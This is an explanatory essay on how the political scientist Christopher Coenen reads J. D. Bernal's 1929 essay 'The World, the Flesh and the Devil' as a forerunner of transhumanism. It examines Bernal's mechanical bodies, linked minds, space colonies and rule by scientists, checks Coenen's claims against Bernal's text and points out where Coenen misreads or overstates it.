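# Christopher Coenen on J. D. Bernal as a Forerunner of Posthuman and Machine Futures

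## Coenen, Bernal and the claim in outline

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish-born crystallographer who worked mainly in England and used X-rays to study the structure of molecules, including biological ones. He was also a communist, and in the 1930s he became one of the most prominent "red scientists", British researchers on the far left who campaigned over how society should organise and pay for science. In 1929, while still in his twenties, he published a short book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, named after the three traditional enemies of the soul in Christian teaching. In the book, Bernal forecast colonies in space, human brains living on in artificial bodies, and brains linked electrically to each other.

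Christopher Coenen, a political scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that Bernal's essay and a few British texts from around the same time already contain nearly everything that today's transhumanists hope for. In *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (2014), Coenen defines transhumanism as a worldview and a movement whose adherents want science and technology to transform the human body, mind and civilisation. A posthuman is a being that might result from this, descended from humans or made by them but no longer tied to the human body or to human limits. Coenen also often uses the term "technoscience" for science and technology as a single enterprise, in which nobody can cleanly separate research from the making of new devices.

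Mind uploading and the singularity are two prominent predictions in present-day transhumanism. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In Hofkirchner and Kreowski's collection *Transhumanism* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains the idea behind it, which is that a good enough simulation of a brain would also simulate the mind, and with enough detail would amount to a replica. The singularity is a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to an entry on the website Critical Posthumanism, the statistician I. J. Good stated the underlying idea in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in 1993. Bernal wrote before there were electronic computers, so neither prediction could appear in his essay in its modern form.

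### The nanotechnology study

Coenen's field is technology assessment, which studies the likely consequences of new technologies, largely to advise parliaments and governments. He joined the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe in 2002, according to its staff page, *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*. Until 2009 he worked in the office that ITAS runs for the German parliament, the Bundestag. He has also advised the European Parliament and has edited the journal *NanoEthics* since 2013, according to *Christopher Coenen*, a biographical note from the museum ZKM.

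In 2001 the parliamentary office had begun a study of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. The field was already associated with the American engineer Eric Drexler, who had promised in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny machines would make virtually anything from common materials, without labour or ecological harm. He expected medicine based on them to bring indefinite lifespans around 2040, but he also warned that self-replicating machines might get out of control and destroy everything. The computer scientist Bill Joy took up such warnings in a widely read essay of 2000, and German newspapers joined in. Mainstream nanotechnologists were by then distancing themselves from Drexler.

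Coenen (2014), in *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, recalls how the office's director, Herbert Paschen, thought a sober report for members of parliament should handle these visions. They would have their own chapter and be left entirely out of the chapters on the state of the science and its applications.

Coenen was given that chapter to write. He tells the story in Werkleitz's *Transhumanism's Core* (2021), a festival podcast. The German transcript doesn't name the speaker, but the festival's page for the episode names Coenen, and the career described in the transcript is plainly his. During the study, the team came across an American report on the "convergence" of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It came out of a workshop initiated by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, where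 some participants had seriously discussed uploading minds to computers. Drexler was by then an outsider, whereas these participants were officials and research managers with budgets.

In the Werkleitz transcript, Coenen says he then learned that an organised transhumanist movement existed and realised that he already knew its ideas. He had come across them in Bernal and H. G. Wells while studying utopian thought in the 1990s. The movement's ideas seemed to him almost the same, now applied to newer technologies.

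This is a good reason to take the old texts seriously, but recognizing Bernal's ideas in a government report doesn't show that they came from him. A reader who knows Bernal well would see the likeness even if nobody in Washington had read his book. To explain how the ideas travelled, Coenen points mostly to science fiction and to what he calls "subterranean" influences outside the universities. He concedes that people had largely forgotten the tradition by the time of the revival. In the abstract of a later chapter, *Transcending Natural Limitations* (2021), he goes further and traces present-day transhumanism to military research, the new computer industry and the counterculture of the 1970s. That is consistent with British origins if the ideas are British and the people who revived them were mostly American. Still, it makes his case much stronger about the content of the ideas than about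 who read whom.

Coenen also sympathises with the old left-wing visionaries and not with their rich successors, which is relevant when he contrasts the two. He calls Bernal's essay a masterpiece and the writings of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known living prophet of the singularity, often dull. re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Christopher Coenen* (2025), which announces his conference talk, presents transhumanism as part of the thinking that today's oligarchs use to attack democracy.

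### From Reade to Bernal

The two articles of 2014 carry most of the historical argument, and the lineage in them has four main steps.

It begins with Winwood Reade, an English explorer of Africa who was in contact with Charles Darwin. In 1872 Reade published *The Martyrdom of Man*, a history of the world whose last two sections turn to the future. "These bodies which now we wear belong to the lower animals," he wrote, and he predicted that science would one day transform them. Humanity would then abolish disease, invent immortality, spread into space and think and act as one, as the members of a primeval clan had done. Coenen finds in these pages the contempt for the body, the hostility to Christianity combined with a quasi-religious tone, the very distant time horizon and the hope that a transformed humanity will rule the universe like a god. Reade also believed that knowing the laws of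 life would make the future as predictable as the movements of the planets. He had no idea how science would transform the body, and wrote that it would work by means "which we cannot conjecture".

Reade had only expressed a hope, but Wells gave a reason for not stopping at a perfected society of ordinary humans. In a lecture to the Royal Institution in January 1902, he criticised Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, who had designed a stable social order to replace the one he saw breaking up. Wells said that Comte's plan had to stop with human beings because Comte could imagine nothing higher. He thought this was forgivable in a thinker of the early nineteenth century, but not in people born since Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), who knew that humanity was only the present phase of a much longer development. If humanity is not final, no arrangement of society that suits people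 as they are can be final either. Wells, and after him Haldane and Bernal, also put more weight on political reform than Reade, who had expected science alone to improve the human condition.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a friend of Bernal's, brought the laboratory into speculation about the human future. In *Daedalus*, a paper he read to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923, he imagined, among other things, ectogenesis, the growing of babies outside the womb, which Aldous Huxley later made famous in *Brave New World*. Like Bernal, Haldane later became a communist and a "red scientist". But his future humans were still organisms, and he and his fellow biologist Julian Huxley imagined the species developing slowly, over tens of thousands of years.

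Bernal's new contribution was the machine. Coenen makes this point most bluntly in *Geteilte Körperlichkeit und verteilte Körperlichkeit*, a published conversation (Coenen, Gunkel and Stoff 2024). Haldane, Huxley and the novelist Olaf Stapledon needed long ages to change humans, he says, while in Bernal the "mechanical man" continues human evolution and is simply built. Bernal's route is faster, and it also breaks with biology. Coenen sees a similar idea in the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's remark, at a scientific symposium in the early 1960s, that nobody need wait thousands of years for humans suited to space travel. The Critical Posthumanism entry otherwise summarises Coenen's lineage well, but it obscures this distinction by listing Haldane and Bernal together as biologists.

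Coenen credits different writers with different parts of transhumanism. *Transhumanism and its Genesis* says that Reade drew up the "blueprint" for the "ideological nucleus" of modern transhumanism. In the companion article, Coenen applies the word "blueprint" to the work of transhumanists since the 1870s collectively. He never applies it to Bernal's work alone. Bernal's part is the technological remaking of the body. Coenen's broadest claim about Bernal's essay is that, *together with* the older essays and some works of the 1930s, it foreshadows almost all core elements of today's transhumanism. He finds much longer lifespans and perfect control over the emotions, for instance, in Haldane and Julian Huxley. The exceptions he lists are cryonics (the freezing of the dead for later revival), visions based on the digital revolution and, arguably, those based on nanotechnology. The second exception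 is large, since uploading and the singularity as people now describe them both depend on computers.

The first and last steps are in some tension. In the 2024 conversation, Coenen says that Reade had all the core ideas. In the companion article, however, he says that the merger of humanity with its machines became the main element in transhumanism's power to awe and frighten, above all in Bernal, and Reade describes no such merger. The two statements are consistent only if "core ideas" means the goals (new bodies, immortality, space, a united humanity) and excludes the means. On that reading, Reade shared most of Kurzweil's goals, and Bernal was the first in this line to describe in any detail how people might achieve them.

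### Why 1870 to 1930

Coenen's dates also come from these two books. He argues that British writers worked out the whole ideology between about 1870 and 1930, and that later changes were technical modernisation. In the abstract of *The earth as our footstool* (2015), he similarly says that the visions have stayed more or less the same, apart from updates to the relevant sciences and technologies.

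The starting date depends on Darwin. People had hoped to defeat death since the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, and Francis Bacon, Condorcet and William Godwin had expected science or reason to improve the body. Coenen doesn't deny this, but argues that these writers could hope for better or longer-lived humans without asking what would come after humans. That question became pressing once geology had shown that the past was millions of years long and the theory of evolution had made the human species one stage in that history. In the podcast he traces the fascination with this history further back, to the poet Shelley and to Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, who marvelled at the immense history of life. He doesn't count them as transhumanists, because they had no programme for replacing the body.

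Reade and Wells were only partly Darwinian. They took common descent and a very long timescale from Darwin but, as Coenen stresses, they also believed that natural and human history were heading towards ever greater mastery over nature. Darwin's theory supplies no such direction, because natural selection has no goal.

Others date the origins of transhumanism differently. Transhumanists usually trace it to the Enlightenment, and one of them, Max More, has proposed a new calendar that would begin with the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*, according to Critical Posthumanism. Hofkirchner and Kreowski place the roots in the 1920s and 1930s. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If transhumanism requires only faith in reason's power over nature, it can begin with Bacon. If it requires the idea that humanity is a passing stage, it begins around the 1870s, and if it requires a technical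 proposal for getting past that stage, the 1920s are a better starting point. Coenen uses the second definition, so his lineage can begin with an explorer who made no technical proposals.

According to the podcast, such visions faded from view between 1930 and their revival because of economic depression, dictatorship and war. They survived as part of larger creeds, often communist ones, until Americans in the 1970s began to turn them into a separate movement.

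### Three interpretations

Why did anyone want to believe this? *Transhumanism and its Genesis* contains three answers, which Coenen offers as complementary and not as rivals.

Coenen's name for the first is human self-assertion after Darwin. It draws on Immanuel Kant's account of the sublime, the feeling that something overwhelmingly vast or powerful arouses in us. We feel our physical weakness, then discover something in our minds that the vastness cannot humble. Nineteenth-century science made nature seem far bigger and humans far more like animals. In Coenen's reading, Reade and Wells restored human dignity by moving it into the future. They imagined that the mind that has grasped this immensity will one day rule it, in a body worthy of the task. Coenen uses the term "technoscientific sublime" for the resulting mix of awe and fear at the prospect of limitless technological progress.

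The second is "an empire to end all empires". Reade wrote his history after two journeys through Africa, at the height of British power, and presented every past empire as a step towards humanity's empire over nature. Wells wanted a world state based on reason and science. Coenen sees both as trying to keep the imperial dream but purify it, by making the universe the object of conquest. Haldane and Bernal then removed the remaining racism. This reading fits Reade very well. The case for Bernal is thinner, because Coenen's evidence here is biographical, namely that Haldane and Bernal both spent much of their lives supporting science in colonies and former colonies.

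Bernal matters most to the third interpretation, transhumanism as an ideology for technoscience. The First World War had shown what states could do with applied science. Bernal, Haldane, Wells and Julian Huxley all campaigned for better funding, better organisation and a larger public role for it, against elites who in their view understood none of it and a church that stood in its way. Coenen thinks these pioneers knowingly used spectacular pictures of the future to fascinate the public and loosen religion's hold. His best evidence is Haldane's statement in the early 1930s that pictures of the future are myths, and that myths have a real influence on the present. This is good evidence of Haldane's intentions but weaker evidence of Bernal's, since Bernal didn't write it and had published his own essay a few years earlier.

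## Bernal's scheme: mechanical bodies, linked minds and space colonies

### One field at a time

Bernal (1929), in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, begins by asking how to study the future scientifically. Nobody can observe it or experiment on it, which leaves only prediction. He thinks two errors spoil most predictions: wishful thinking leads people to fill the future with whatever they lack now, and habit leads them to mistake the accidents of their own society for permanent features of the universe. Wishful thinking does more harm to forecasts of the near future, because we care about the people in it, while habit does more harm to forecasts of the distant future. He thinks habit is why even enlightened prophets stop at some static utopia.

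His remedy comes from geology. Charles Lyell had explained the earth's past by forces still at work, and Bernal assumes that the present state of things, and the forces acting in it, already contain the future. Because the sciences constantly affect one another and nobody can predict how fast each will advance, he supposes that one field advances while everything else stands still, does the same for the next field, and then combines the results. The combined picture has to be consistent, so no field can rely on techniques that another hasn't reached yet. It also has to allow for progress in one field making whole branches of another pointless. He leaves out discoveries that nobody has yet imagined, although he admits that one of them could change the whole course of events.

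The title names Bernal's three fields. The world is inanimate nature, the flesh is living things and above all the human body, and the devil is human desire, fear and stupidity. He projects what people might build in the first two fields. He thinks psychology is too primitive for such projections, hardly better than physics in Aristotle's time, so for the devil he only estimates how far mental obstacles might slow progress in the other two. It's hard to tell how literally he meant the result. He says readers should take his account of the new body "rather as a fable", yet in the last chapter he gives the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

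### The mechanical man

Bernal sees two ways of changing the human species. One, which Haldane favoured, is to alter the germ plasm, the hereditary material that parents pass to their children. Bernal expects this to be slow and thinks flesh and blood would eventually limit what it could achieve. He also calls the germ plasm "a very inaccessible unit", an objection that has since weakened. In a 1968 foreword he himself called the double helix, the structure of DNA, the greatest discovery in all modern science.

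The other way is to alter the body directly, which people have in a sense always done. An ape-like ancestor who picked up a stone temporarily added a foreign object to his body, and clothes and spectacles are more lasting additions. All of these stay outside the living tissue, and for Bernal the decisive step is to put such objects inside it.

Bernal favours mechanical bodies because he judges the body by what it does for the mind. Once machines do the heavy work and chemists can supply food, he argues, most of the body is a very inefficient way of keeping a brain going. He calls a civilised worker's limbs "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food. He also thinks complicated machinery demands more senses and finer control than any natural body has.

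Bernal first imagines an emergency in which an eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or finds his cells worn out beyond repair, and must give up either his body or his life. Bernal thinks that a brain supplied with fresh blood is alive and can think. He says the experiment has already succeeded on a dog, and counts this as three-quarters of the way to a human. He doesn't say whose experiment it was, but he may have meant the early Soviet attempts to revive a dog with a kind of heart-lung machine, which Coenen and colleagues mention. A brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would have to connect its nerves to apparatus that can send and receive electrical signals. Bernal allows that people might also make the change gradually, by training spare nerves to detect radio waves, infra-red light or X-rays.

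If the first patients found this existence tolerable, it might become the usual next stage after an ordinary life. A person would develop in one of Haldane's artificial wombs, then spend 60 to 120 years in what Bernal calls a "larval" existence, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgery would follow, which he compares to the chrysalis stage of an insect and admits would be "complicated and rather unpleasant". After learning to use the new senses and limbs, the patient would be a mechanical man, a human brain in an artificial body. He would still die, but three hundred or perhaps a thousand years later, when his brain cells gave out.

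Bernal describes one such body in detail, designed for scientific rather than aesthetic purposes. A short cylinder of rigid, fibrous material holds the brain, which floats in a liquid like the one around it in the skull. Blood vessels connect the brain to an artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside the cylinder, which might consist largely of living organs. The eyes stay attached at the front and look into an optical box, where they can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Smell and taste become chemical tests. The limbs resemble those of a crustacean and range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and special organs repair the others.

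Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* compares the result to a "brain in a vat" with a distributed system of devices in place of a body. Many of the senses and limbs are separate machines far away from the brain. Different people operate them as needed, so they share parts of their bodies before they share any thoughts. Since these machines can do most of the travelling, most brains could stay in one safe place.

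### Why "normal man" is a dead end

Bernal expects readers to find this creature monstrous, and also unnecessary, since people could control better machines with the bodies they already have. He replies that a transformed person might at first perform worse than a healthy one but "would still be better off than a dead man". He also argues that the built-in limits of the human body and mind must sooner or later hold back further development, and that mechanised people will have the advantage from then on. He concludes that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end", while the mechanical man, who seems to break with evolution, continues it.

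This draws on Bernal's view of evolution, in which nature can't start afresh. Instead, it gives a new use to an organ that has lost its old one, as when part of a fish's gut became a swim bladder and the swim bladder became a lung. Surgeons would also begin with existing organs, but they would have many more methods to choose from. In the mechanical man, new abilities continue to develop without the old mechanism of growth and reproduction. But Bernal also calls evolution only a way of reaching "a shifting equilibrium with an environment". If that's all it is, a species that copes well with its environment hasn't failed by staying the same. It is at a dead end only if abilities ought to go on growing, which is a value judgement that doesn't follow from evolution.

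The essay's web transcriber, who signs as CRS, calls the argument "balderdash". CRS objects that ordinary people could control flexible machines just as easily, and that the transformed people would keep the same brains, so it's unclear how they could surpass normal psychological limits. They might well think worse, because the brain evolved together with the body, and fever or drink already disturbs both at once. CRS adds that since Bernal himself counts tools as part of the effective body, the tools can evolve instead of the body.

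This objection is convincing against the mechanical man on his own. Bernal concedes part of it in a later chapter, "Synthesis", where he predicts that people will alter the body without considering the effects on the mind, and that these effects may "wreck the whole organism". His best reply would have been the next step of his scheme, which does extend what a brain can do, by joining it to other brains. But he never explains why people would have to give up their bodies to be joined. Without such a reason, the only argument left for the cylinder is the extra centuries of life.

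### From linked brains to light

Once surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, joining brains is technically a small step, because they can also connect the nerve, by wire or radio, to a cell in somebody else's brain. Bernal expects people to use this at first to exchange thoughts more exactly when they work together. The connections would then become more and more permanent, until two or more brains functioned as one organism, which he calls a compound mind.

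The members of Bernal's compound mind keep "a certain individuality", because the network of cells within each brain is denser than the network joining it to the others. Each would mostly pursue its own mental development and communicate with the others for common purposes. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice of December 1929 in the archive Papers Past, went further than Bernal and said that science would eventually abolish man's separate individuality.

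Linking minds does remove a barrier between people, since members would share memories and feel each other's feelings. Bernal calls this ecstasy "in the literal sense", meaning that people would stand outside themselves. Members would still die as their brain cells wore out, but their memories and feelings would first pass "almost completely to the common stock", and newer brains would replace them. The compound mind could therefore go on for ever, "barring cataclysmic accidents".

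Coenen's summary is slightly off here. Bernal says that the "multiple individual", the group, becomes immortal at this stage. Coenen instead lists "a quasi-immortality of individual minds" in a larger structure of humans and machines among the ideas that the essay foreshadows. The German transcript from Werkleitz has "the many individuals" becoming immortal, even if they suffer catastrophic accidents. That looks like a mistranslation of Bernal's phrase and is probably not Coenen's own reading.

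Coenen's word "quasi" is partly justified, since nearly everything that a dead member remembered and felt survives in the others, but this leaves open whether the member survives. Bernal grants that this may seem "only a way of cheating death". He replies that each brain will feel itself part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical believer feels part of a sect. That gives members a reason to mind their own deaths less, but it doesn't show that they live on.

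Members of a compound mind would also specialise. Some might maintain the others and some might concentrate on the senses, and they needn't all have "the same rank of importance". Bernal calls the resulting hierarchy a complex mind. It could perceive the slow changes of geological ages as movement and distinguish the fastest vibrations in nature. It could use remote machines, which Bernal calls "angels", to explore the interiors of stars and living cells and even direct their motions. Coenen applies the word "angels" to the complex minds themselves, which makes them sound more heavenly than they do in Bernal's text.

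Next Bernal turns to the material of the brain. He expects people to make living matter and then to improve on it, with a thousand materials for every one that nature had. This new matter would gradually take over memory, reflexes and other "inferior functions of the brain". The brain would spread out into separate groups of cells, or even single cells, across a considerable space. It could no longer move about, but people could now reach every part of it to repair or replace it. He thinks this would ensure "a practical eternity of existence", since consciousness would continue even when a synthetic device replaced an organic cell. (A misprint in the Marxists Internet Archive's text of Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, "not" for "now", makes the parts inaccessible and reverses the point.)

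A brain escapes death altogether only at this stage. Bernal asserts without argument that consciousness would survive the replacement. He is also writing about "the compound man" by this point, so it's uncertain how much of any individual mind would be left to live forever. Coenen's phrase fits this stage better than the earlier one, but not perfectly.

In Bernal's scheme, humanity's natural heritage gradually dwindles to a "curious relic", and a new life with "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old" replaces it. In the conversation with Coenen and colleagues, Coenen says that technical things replace all life on earth as well as the human body. This is too broad, because Bernal writes of "the direct line of mankind", calls the replacement a new form of life, and elsewhere has the earth return to a more natural state.

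Bernal describes the last step in only a few lines. He writes that "consciousness itself may end or vanish" in a humanity that has become "completely etherialized", which is surprising in a story about postponing death. Humanity would lose its close-knit organisms and become "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation", in the end "perhaps resolving itself entirely into light". Bernal doesn't know whether this would be an end or a beginning.

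### The space globe

Bernal had designed the space colonies in an earlier chapter, on the material world, in which, by his own rule, human beings stay as they are. His case for leaving the earth is largely about energy. Even if people used all the sunlight that reaches the earth, they would use only one part in two billion of the sun's output. Rockets would take them into space, where ships with metal wings acres in size might sail on the pressure of sunlight. Taking off and landing would be harder than travelling through space, so crews would want bases there for repairs and supplies. Scientists would move there next, and then anyone dissatisfied with life on earth.

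The permanent version is a hollow globe about ten miles across. The builders attach a ship to an asteroid about a hundred yards wide, hollow out the asteroid and use the removed material to make a first shell. They then rework the shell with better materials, making it larger and thinner. Most of the material comes from asteroids, moons or the rings of Saturn.

The globe's hard, transparent skin keeps the air in and lets sunlight through. Just beneath it, either a fluid like chlorophyll makes carbohydrates out of carbon dioxide, or electrical apparatus collects the energy with the help of enormous thin wings. Further in are stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick, and then the machinery that makes food, controls the climate and recycles all waste. Bernal compares the globe to "an enormously complicated single-celled plant". It can also reproduce, with the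 inhabitants building a new globe against the outside of the old one until the new one can function on its own.

The colonists would live weightless in the middle of the colony. They could fly with short wings, but if they put down a cup of tea, the tea would stay in the air as a trembling ball. Bernal thinks they would need no more government "than in a modern hotel".

He also says that a globe with an interior eight miles across has as much effective space as a countryside 150 miles square, counting fifty feet of air above the ground. A sphere with a radius of four miles has a volume of 4/3 × π × 4³, or about 268 cubic miles. The countryside covers 22,500 square miles, and fifty feet is just under a hundredth of a mile, so it holds about 213 cubic miles. The arithmetic holds up, with the globe about a quarter larger. With the 20,000 to 30,000 inhabitants that Bernal suggests, each would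 have the equivalent of roughly a square mile of country. The comparison depends heavily on the fifty feet, since allowing a hundred would shrink the matching countryside to about 119 miles square.

Bernal worries more about boredom. With so few people, no landscape, few animals and no history around them, the inhabitants might find life extremely dull. He accepts this criticism for people as they are now, but answers that their interests will have changed by then. He points out that scientists already care more about their colleagues than their neighbours, and that ancient Athens was small too. This answer breaks his rule about keeping human beings constant, and he admits that he has to anticipate later chapters "to make globe life plausible".

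As the globes multiply, they compete for sunlight and asteroids, until a colony sets out for another star. The journey would take hundreds or thousands of years, so unless people have changed, only remote descendants of the crew would arrive. Bernal ultimately wants to turn the stars into efficient heat engines, which he thinks could make the universe last many millions of millions of times longer.

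### Combining the results

In "Synthesis", Bernal calls space colonies and mechanical bodies "obviously complementary". Space suits a being that needs little oxygen or food much better than it suits us, and only there would complex minds have enough room and time to use their powers fully. Mechanical people would also make space easier to settle because they don't need globes, the small substitute earths that our bodies would require. Bernal compares this advantage to that of a flexible animal cell over a plant cell with rigid walls. The globe he planned so carefully would therefore be temporary. His method allows for this, since it recognizes that progress in one field can make part of another superfluous.

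In Bernal's essay, ordinary humans can live in space, and they change their bodies because of death and the limits of their minds. Coenen says in the Werkleitz podcast that transhumanism always has behind it the idea that we must overcome the human body because it can't travel into space. That fits Reade, but it doesn't fit Bernal very well.

With both changes in place, Bernal pictures a fairly small number of brain units that use as little energy as possible, connected by radio, with senses and tools spread over immense distances. Because they live mainly in cold, empty space, having no organic material becomes a growing advantage. Their sense of time would also stretch. A tennis player already treats the ball's next position as part of the present, and for these minds the present might include years or centuries.

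Bernal is least confident about the psychology of linked minds. Close links would impair "the very existence of the ego", and each member would have to balance its own personality against the shared one. He also expects feelings to come under conscious control, so that a mind could call up the mood that suits a task. Coenen cites Haldane and Julian Huxley for this idea and for the idea of much longer lives. Both are also in Bernal's essay, so here Coenen understates how much of transhumanism it contains.

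Coenen overstates how unified Bernal expected the future mind to be. He writes of Bernal's "species (techno-)brain" and describes a future humanity that thinks, feels and acts as one, as Reade had hoped. Bernal only asks whether the complex minds will merge into a single intelligence or develop separately and come into conflict. He thinks the distances in space favour separate minds on the whole, although much better communication and more rational conduct might still bring them together.

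## The Marxist and religious roots Coenen finds in the essay

### Against the old order

Coenen treats Bernal's scheme as part of the red scientists' fight against the church and the old elites. He distinguishes it from today's quarrels between transhumanists and religious conservatives, which he regards as a culture war that rarely involves the political order. Bernal and Haldane wanted to replace that order, and the conflict they joined later became the Cold War.

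In the Werkleitz podcast, Coenen says their message was that the old society had to go and a new civilisation run by scientifically minded people should replace it. He adds that the essay came out in a series for a wide readership, especially on the left, and that both men wanted to explain science to politically interested workers. If so, it was odd for Bernal to tell them that the future might belong to a class of experts making up about a tenth of humanity.

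The essay mostly supports Coenen's claim that Bernal and Haldane removed the racism from the imperial dream. Bernal expects eastern countries to catch up with the dominant culture of the West, and he does not divide humanity by race, although he uses "Melanesian" as shorthand for an idle, contented life. But other ways of ranking people remain. Bell and Taillandier (2024) write in *Cosmos-Politanism* that both men favoured a mixture of genetic engineering and eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Most of their evidence comes from Haldane, who attacked eugenicists for passing off social and racial inequality as natural but still wanted to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent". Bernal only mentions in passing a time when authorities will control the "quantity and quality of population". Rose and Rose (2017) write in *Red Scientist*,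 from a collection first published in 1999, that eugenics attracted left-wing geneticists more than crystallographers like Bernal.

Coenen's remark about Wells, that he mainly looked down on the unscientific mind, whoever had it, also describes Bernal well.

In the podcast, Coenen also compares the radical left with the radical right. He thinks both concluded from the First World War that mechanised killing had left no room for the liberal individual or the feudal hero. On the right, the Italian Futurists celebrated machines and despised the traditional body, and the German writer Ernst Jünger made a hero of the mechanised soldier. The right expected technology to make each man a better lone fighter. The left, especially in the Soviet Union, hoped that people would stop fighting each other, merge with their machines and master nature together.

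Bernal's compound mind belongs on the left of this comparison, since its members share memories and feelings and have no enemy to defeat. But Coenen describes the left as hoping that humanity as a whole will become a single collective, while Bernal's last chapter is largely about the possibility that most of humanity will be left out.

### Government by scientists

In that chapter, "Possibility", Bernal asks whether humanity will advance as a whole or split in two. Evolution suggests a split, because more fish stayed in the sea than left it. But humans now form virtually one society, so a new type could develop only as a society within that society. Earlier aristocracies failed to become a new type because they differed only superficially from everyone else and didn't keep advancing. They either fell or their advantages spread to everyone else. Scientists might succeed because their knowledge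 keeps growing.

Bernal expects scientists' power to grow quietly. They would advise governments, and as psychology improved, advice would become more effective and force less so, until the advisory bodies held the real power. The scientists would then do their research and also keep the world running as "an efficient food and comfort machine". They could direct the masses into harmless occupations and keep them docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom".

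Bertrand Russell was appalled by the thought of existing rulers governing in this way. Bernal answers that such a state would be unstable, because its rulers would grow inefficient and the intelligent people they had shut out would overthrow them. He believes only scientists could make the system last, and only as long as they kept extending their power over nature. If they stopped, they would become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". He doesn't consider whether people might also object if scientists kept them docile.

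Bernal brings communism into his argument because the experiments he has in mind need huge funds and freedom from outside control, and he doubts that an ordinary capitalist state would let a scientific corporation become so rich and powerful. He therefore thinks it very probable that the world will first go through a complete proletarian dictatorship, the Marxist term for rule by the working class after a revolution. In a Soviet state that no longer had to fear capitalist attack, the scientific institutions would gradually become the government.

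Bernal calls this "a further stage of the Marxian hierarchy of domination". Marx expected working-class rule to lead to a classless society, but in Bernal's version it leads to a new ruling class, whose members identify with the progress of science more than with any class, nation or "humanity outside science". Coenen recognizes this elitism and compares it to Wells's. The elitism also weakens Coenen's description of the essay as a collectivist project, because the workers' state in the essay is mainly a way to fund science properly.

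### The human zoo

Coenen says Bernal foresees a final split in humanity. In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, he writes that conservatives and old-fashioned utopians "will happily live" in a global utopia on earth, which Bernal calls a "human zoo", while an elite of cyborgs in space secretly controls them. In the Werkleitz podcast, Coenen says the zoo is for people too lazy and pleasure-loving to fulfil humanity's destiny, and that Bernal describes it sarcastically.

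The essay is much more tentative. Bernal first brings up dimorphism at the end of his chapter on the devil, as "still another possibility" besides victory for the "mechanizers" or the "humanizers" who oppose them. He calls it the most unexpected outcome, though not necessarily the least probable.

In the last chapter Bernal names two obstacles to a split. The first is recruitment, because laboratories need more and more routine workers and theoretical science needs more and more first-class minds. Since nobody can tell which babies will become geniuses, scientists have to educate everyone and recruit from ever wider circles. The second is solidarity. Scientists resemble other people in everything except their work, and they would be more shocked than anyone by the suggestion that they were abandoning the bulk of mankind. As long as individual scientists feel this way, Bernal says, dimorphism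 "would be impossible".

Bernal then argues that both obstacles will weaken with time, while the forces driving scientists apart from everyone else grow stronger, so that the balance "might well turn". Even then, the zoo is only one possible outcome. One planet may not have room for both kinds of human, and the "better organized beings" would then have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. Coenen leaves out this possibility, which is far worse than the zoo. Bernal sees space colonies as a "very convenient" way to avoid such a reduction. The old humanity could keep the earth, which "might" then become a zoo so well run that its inhabitants wouldn't know they were there for observation and experiment.

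Bernal gives an even chance to the transformation of humanity in general. The zoo also requires a lasting split, and space colonies early enough to prevent a struggle over the earth, so the same odds don't necessarily apply to it. Coenen states the forecast without Bernal's conditions, but he has some support for it, because Bernal ends by calling the zoo a "possible and probable" solution.

Coenen is less accurate about the people left behind. Bernal calls them "too stupid or too stubborn to change", but he doesn't call them lazy. In the chapter on the devil he even says that they would develop "a fully-balanced humanity" while the others went "groping unsteadily beyond it". Bernal thinks the arrangement should please both sides, with new knowledge for the scientists and the good life on earth for the humanists. This may be ironic, as Coenen thinks, but someone who wasn't sure which side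 was right might naturally say it too. Bernal says elsewhere in the essay that each person must follow his own desires, accepting that his opponent may be as right as he is.

### Marx, Freud and the later Bernal

Rose and Rose say that Bernal wrote the essay "before and while he was becoming a Marxist", although they also say that he joined the Communist Party in the 1920s. Both can be true, since someone can join a party before absorbing its theory. Bell and Taillandier call Bernal an early convert to Marxism and describe his futurism as an "idiosyncratic fusion of Marx and Freud".

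Some of the essay's Marxism is easy to find. Bernal says that the ruling class funds intellectual work and so decides which kinds of mind are rewarded in each age. He thinks the sort of person who becomes a physicist in his own time would have been a scholastic theologian in the Middle Ages. He also wants planned research that employs hundreds of people for many years, and compares the scientists of his day to hunters who will soon have to take up farming. But he thinks that historical factors are roughly cyclical and tend to cancel out in the long run. This is a strange view for a Marxist, since Marx held that class struggle drives history. Bernal also expects either "rationalized capitalism" or Soviet planning to bring plenty for everyone.

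Rose and Rose trace Bernal's optimism partly to the older English socialism of Wells, George Bernard Shaw and the reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb. That socialism relied on exceptionally talented people to plan a better world, and it fits the essay's politics better than Marxism does.

Freud matters more than Marx in the chapter on the devil. Bernal took from psychoanalysis the suggestion that intellectual work is a substitute for more primitive desires that people can't satisfy. This threatens his whole scheme, because if a better psychology helped people satisfy those desires directly, they might have no energy left for science, and humanity might settle permanently into eating, drinking, love-making and dancing.

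Bernal's solution uses Freud's division of the mind into the id (primitive drives), the ego (which deals with reality) and the super-ego (ideals). Rationalists had failed to put the super-ego in charge because its standards left the drives no outlet. People who wanted to act freely on the drives had also failed, because such wishes are too infantile and contradictory to satisfy. Applied psychology would bring the ideals into line with reality and put the energy of the id to use, so that people could have full sexual and intellectual lives. Bernal thinks this makes his mechanical and biological progress "not only possible but almost necessary", since a healthy intellect will want to transform the universe and itself. He gives little reason for this, and a contented person with a good mind might just as well want something else.

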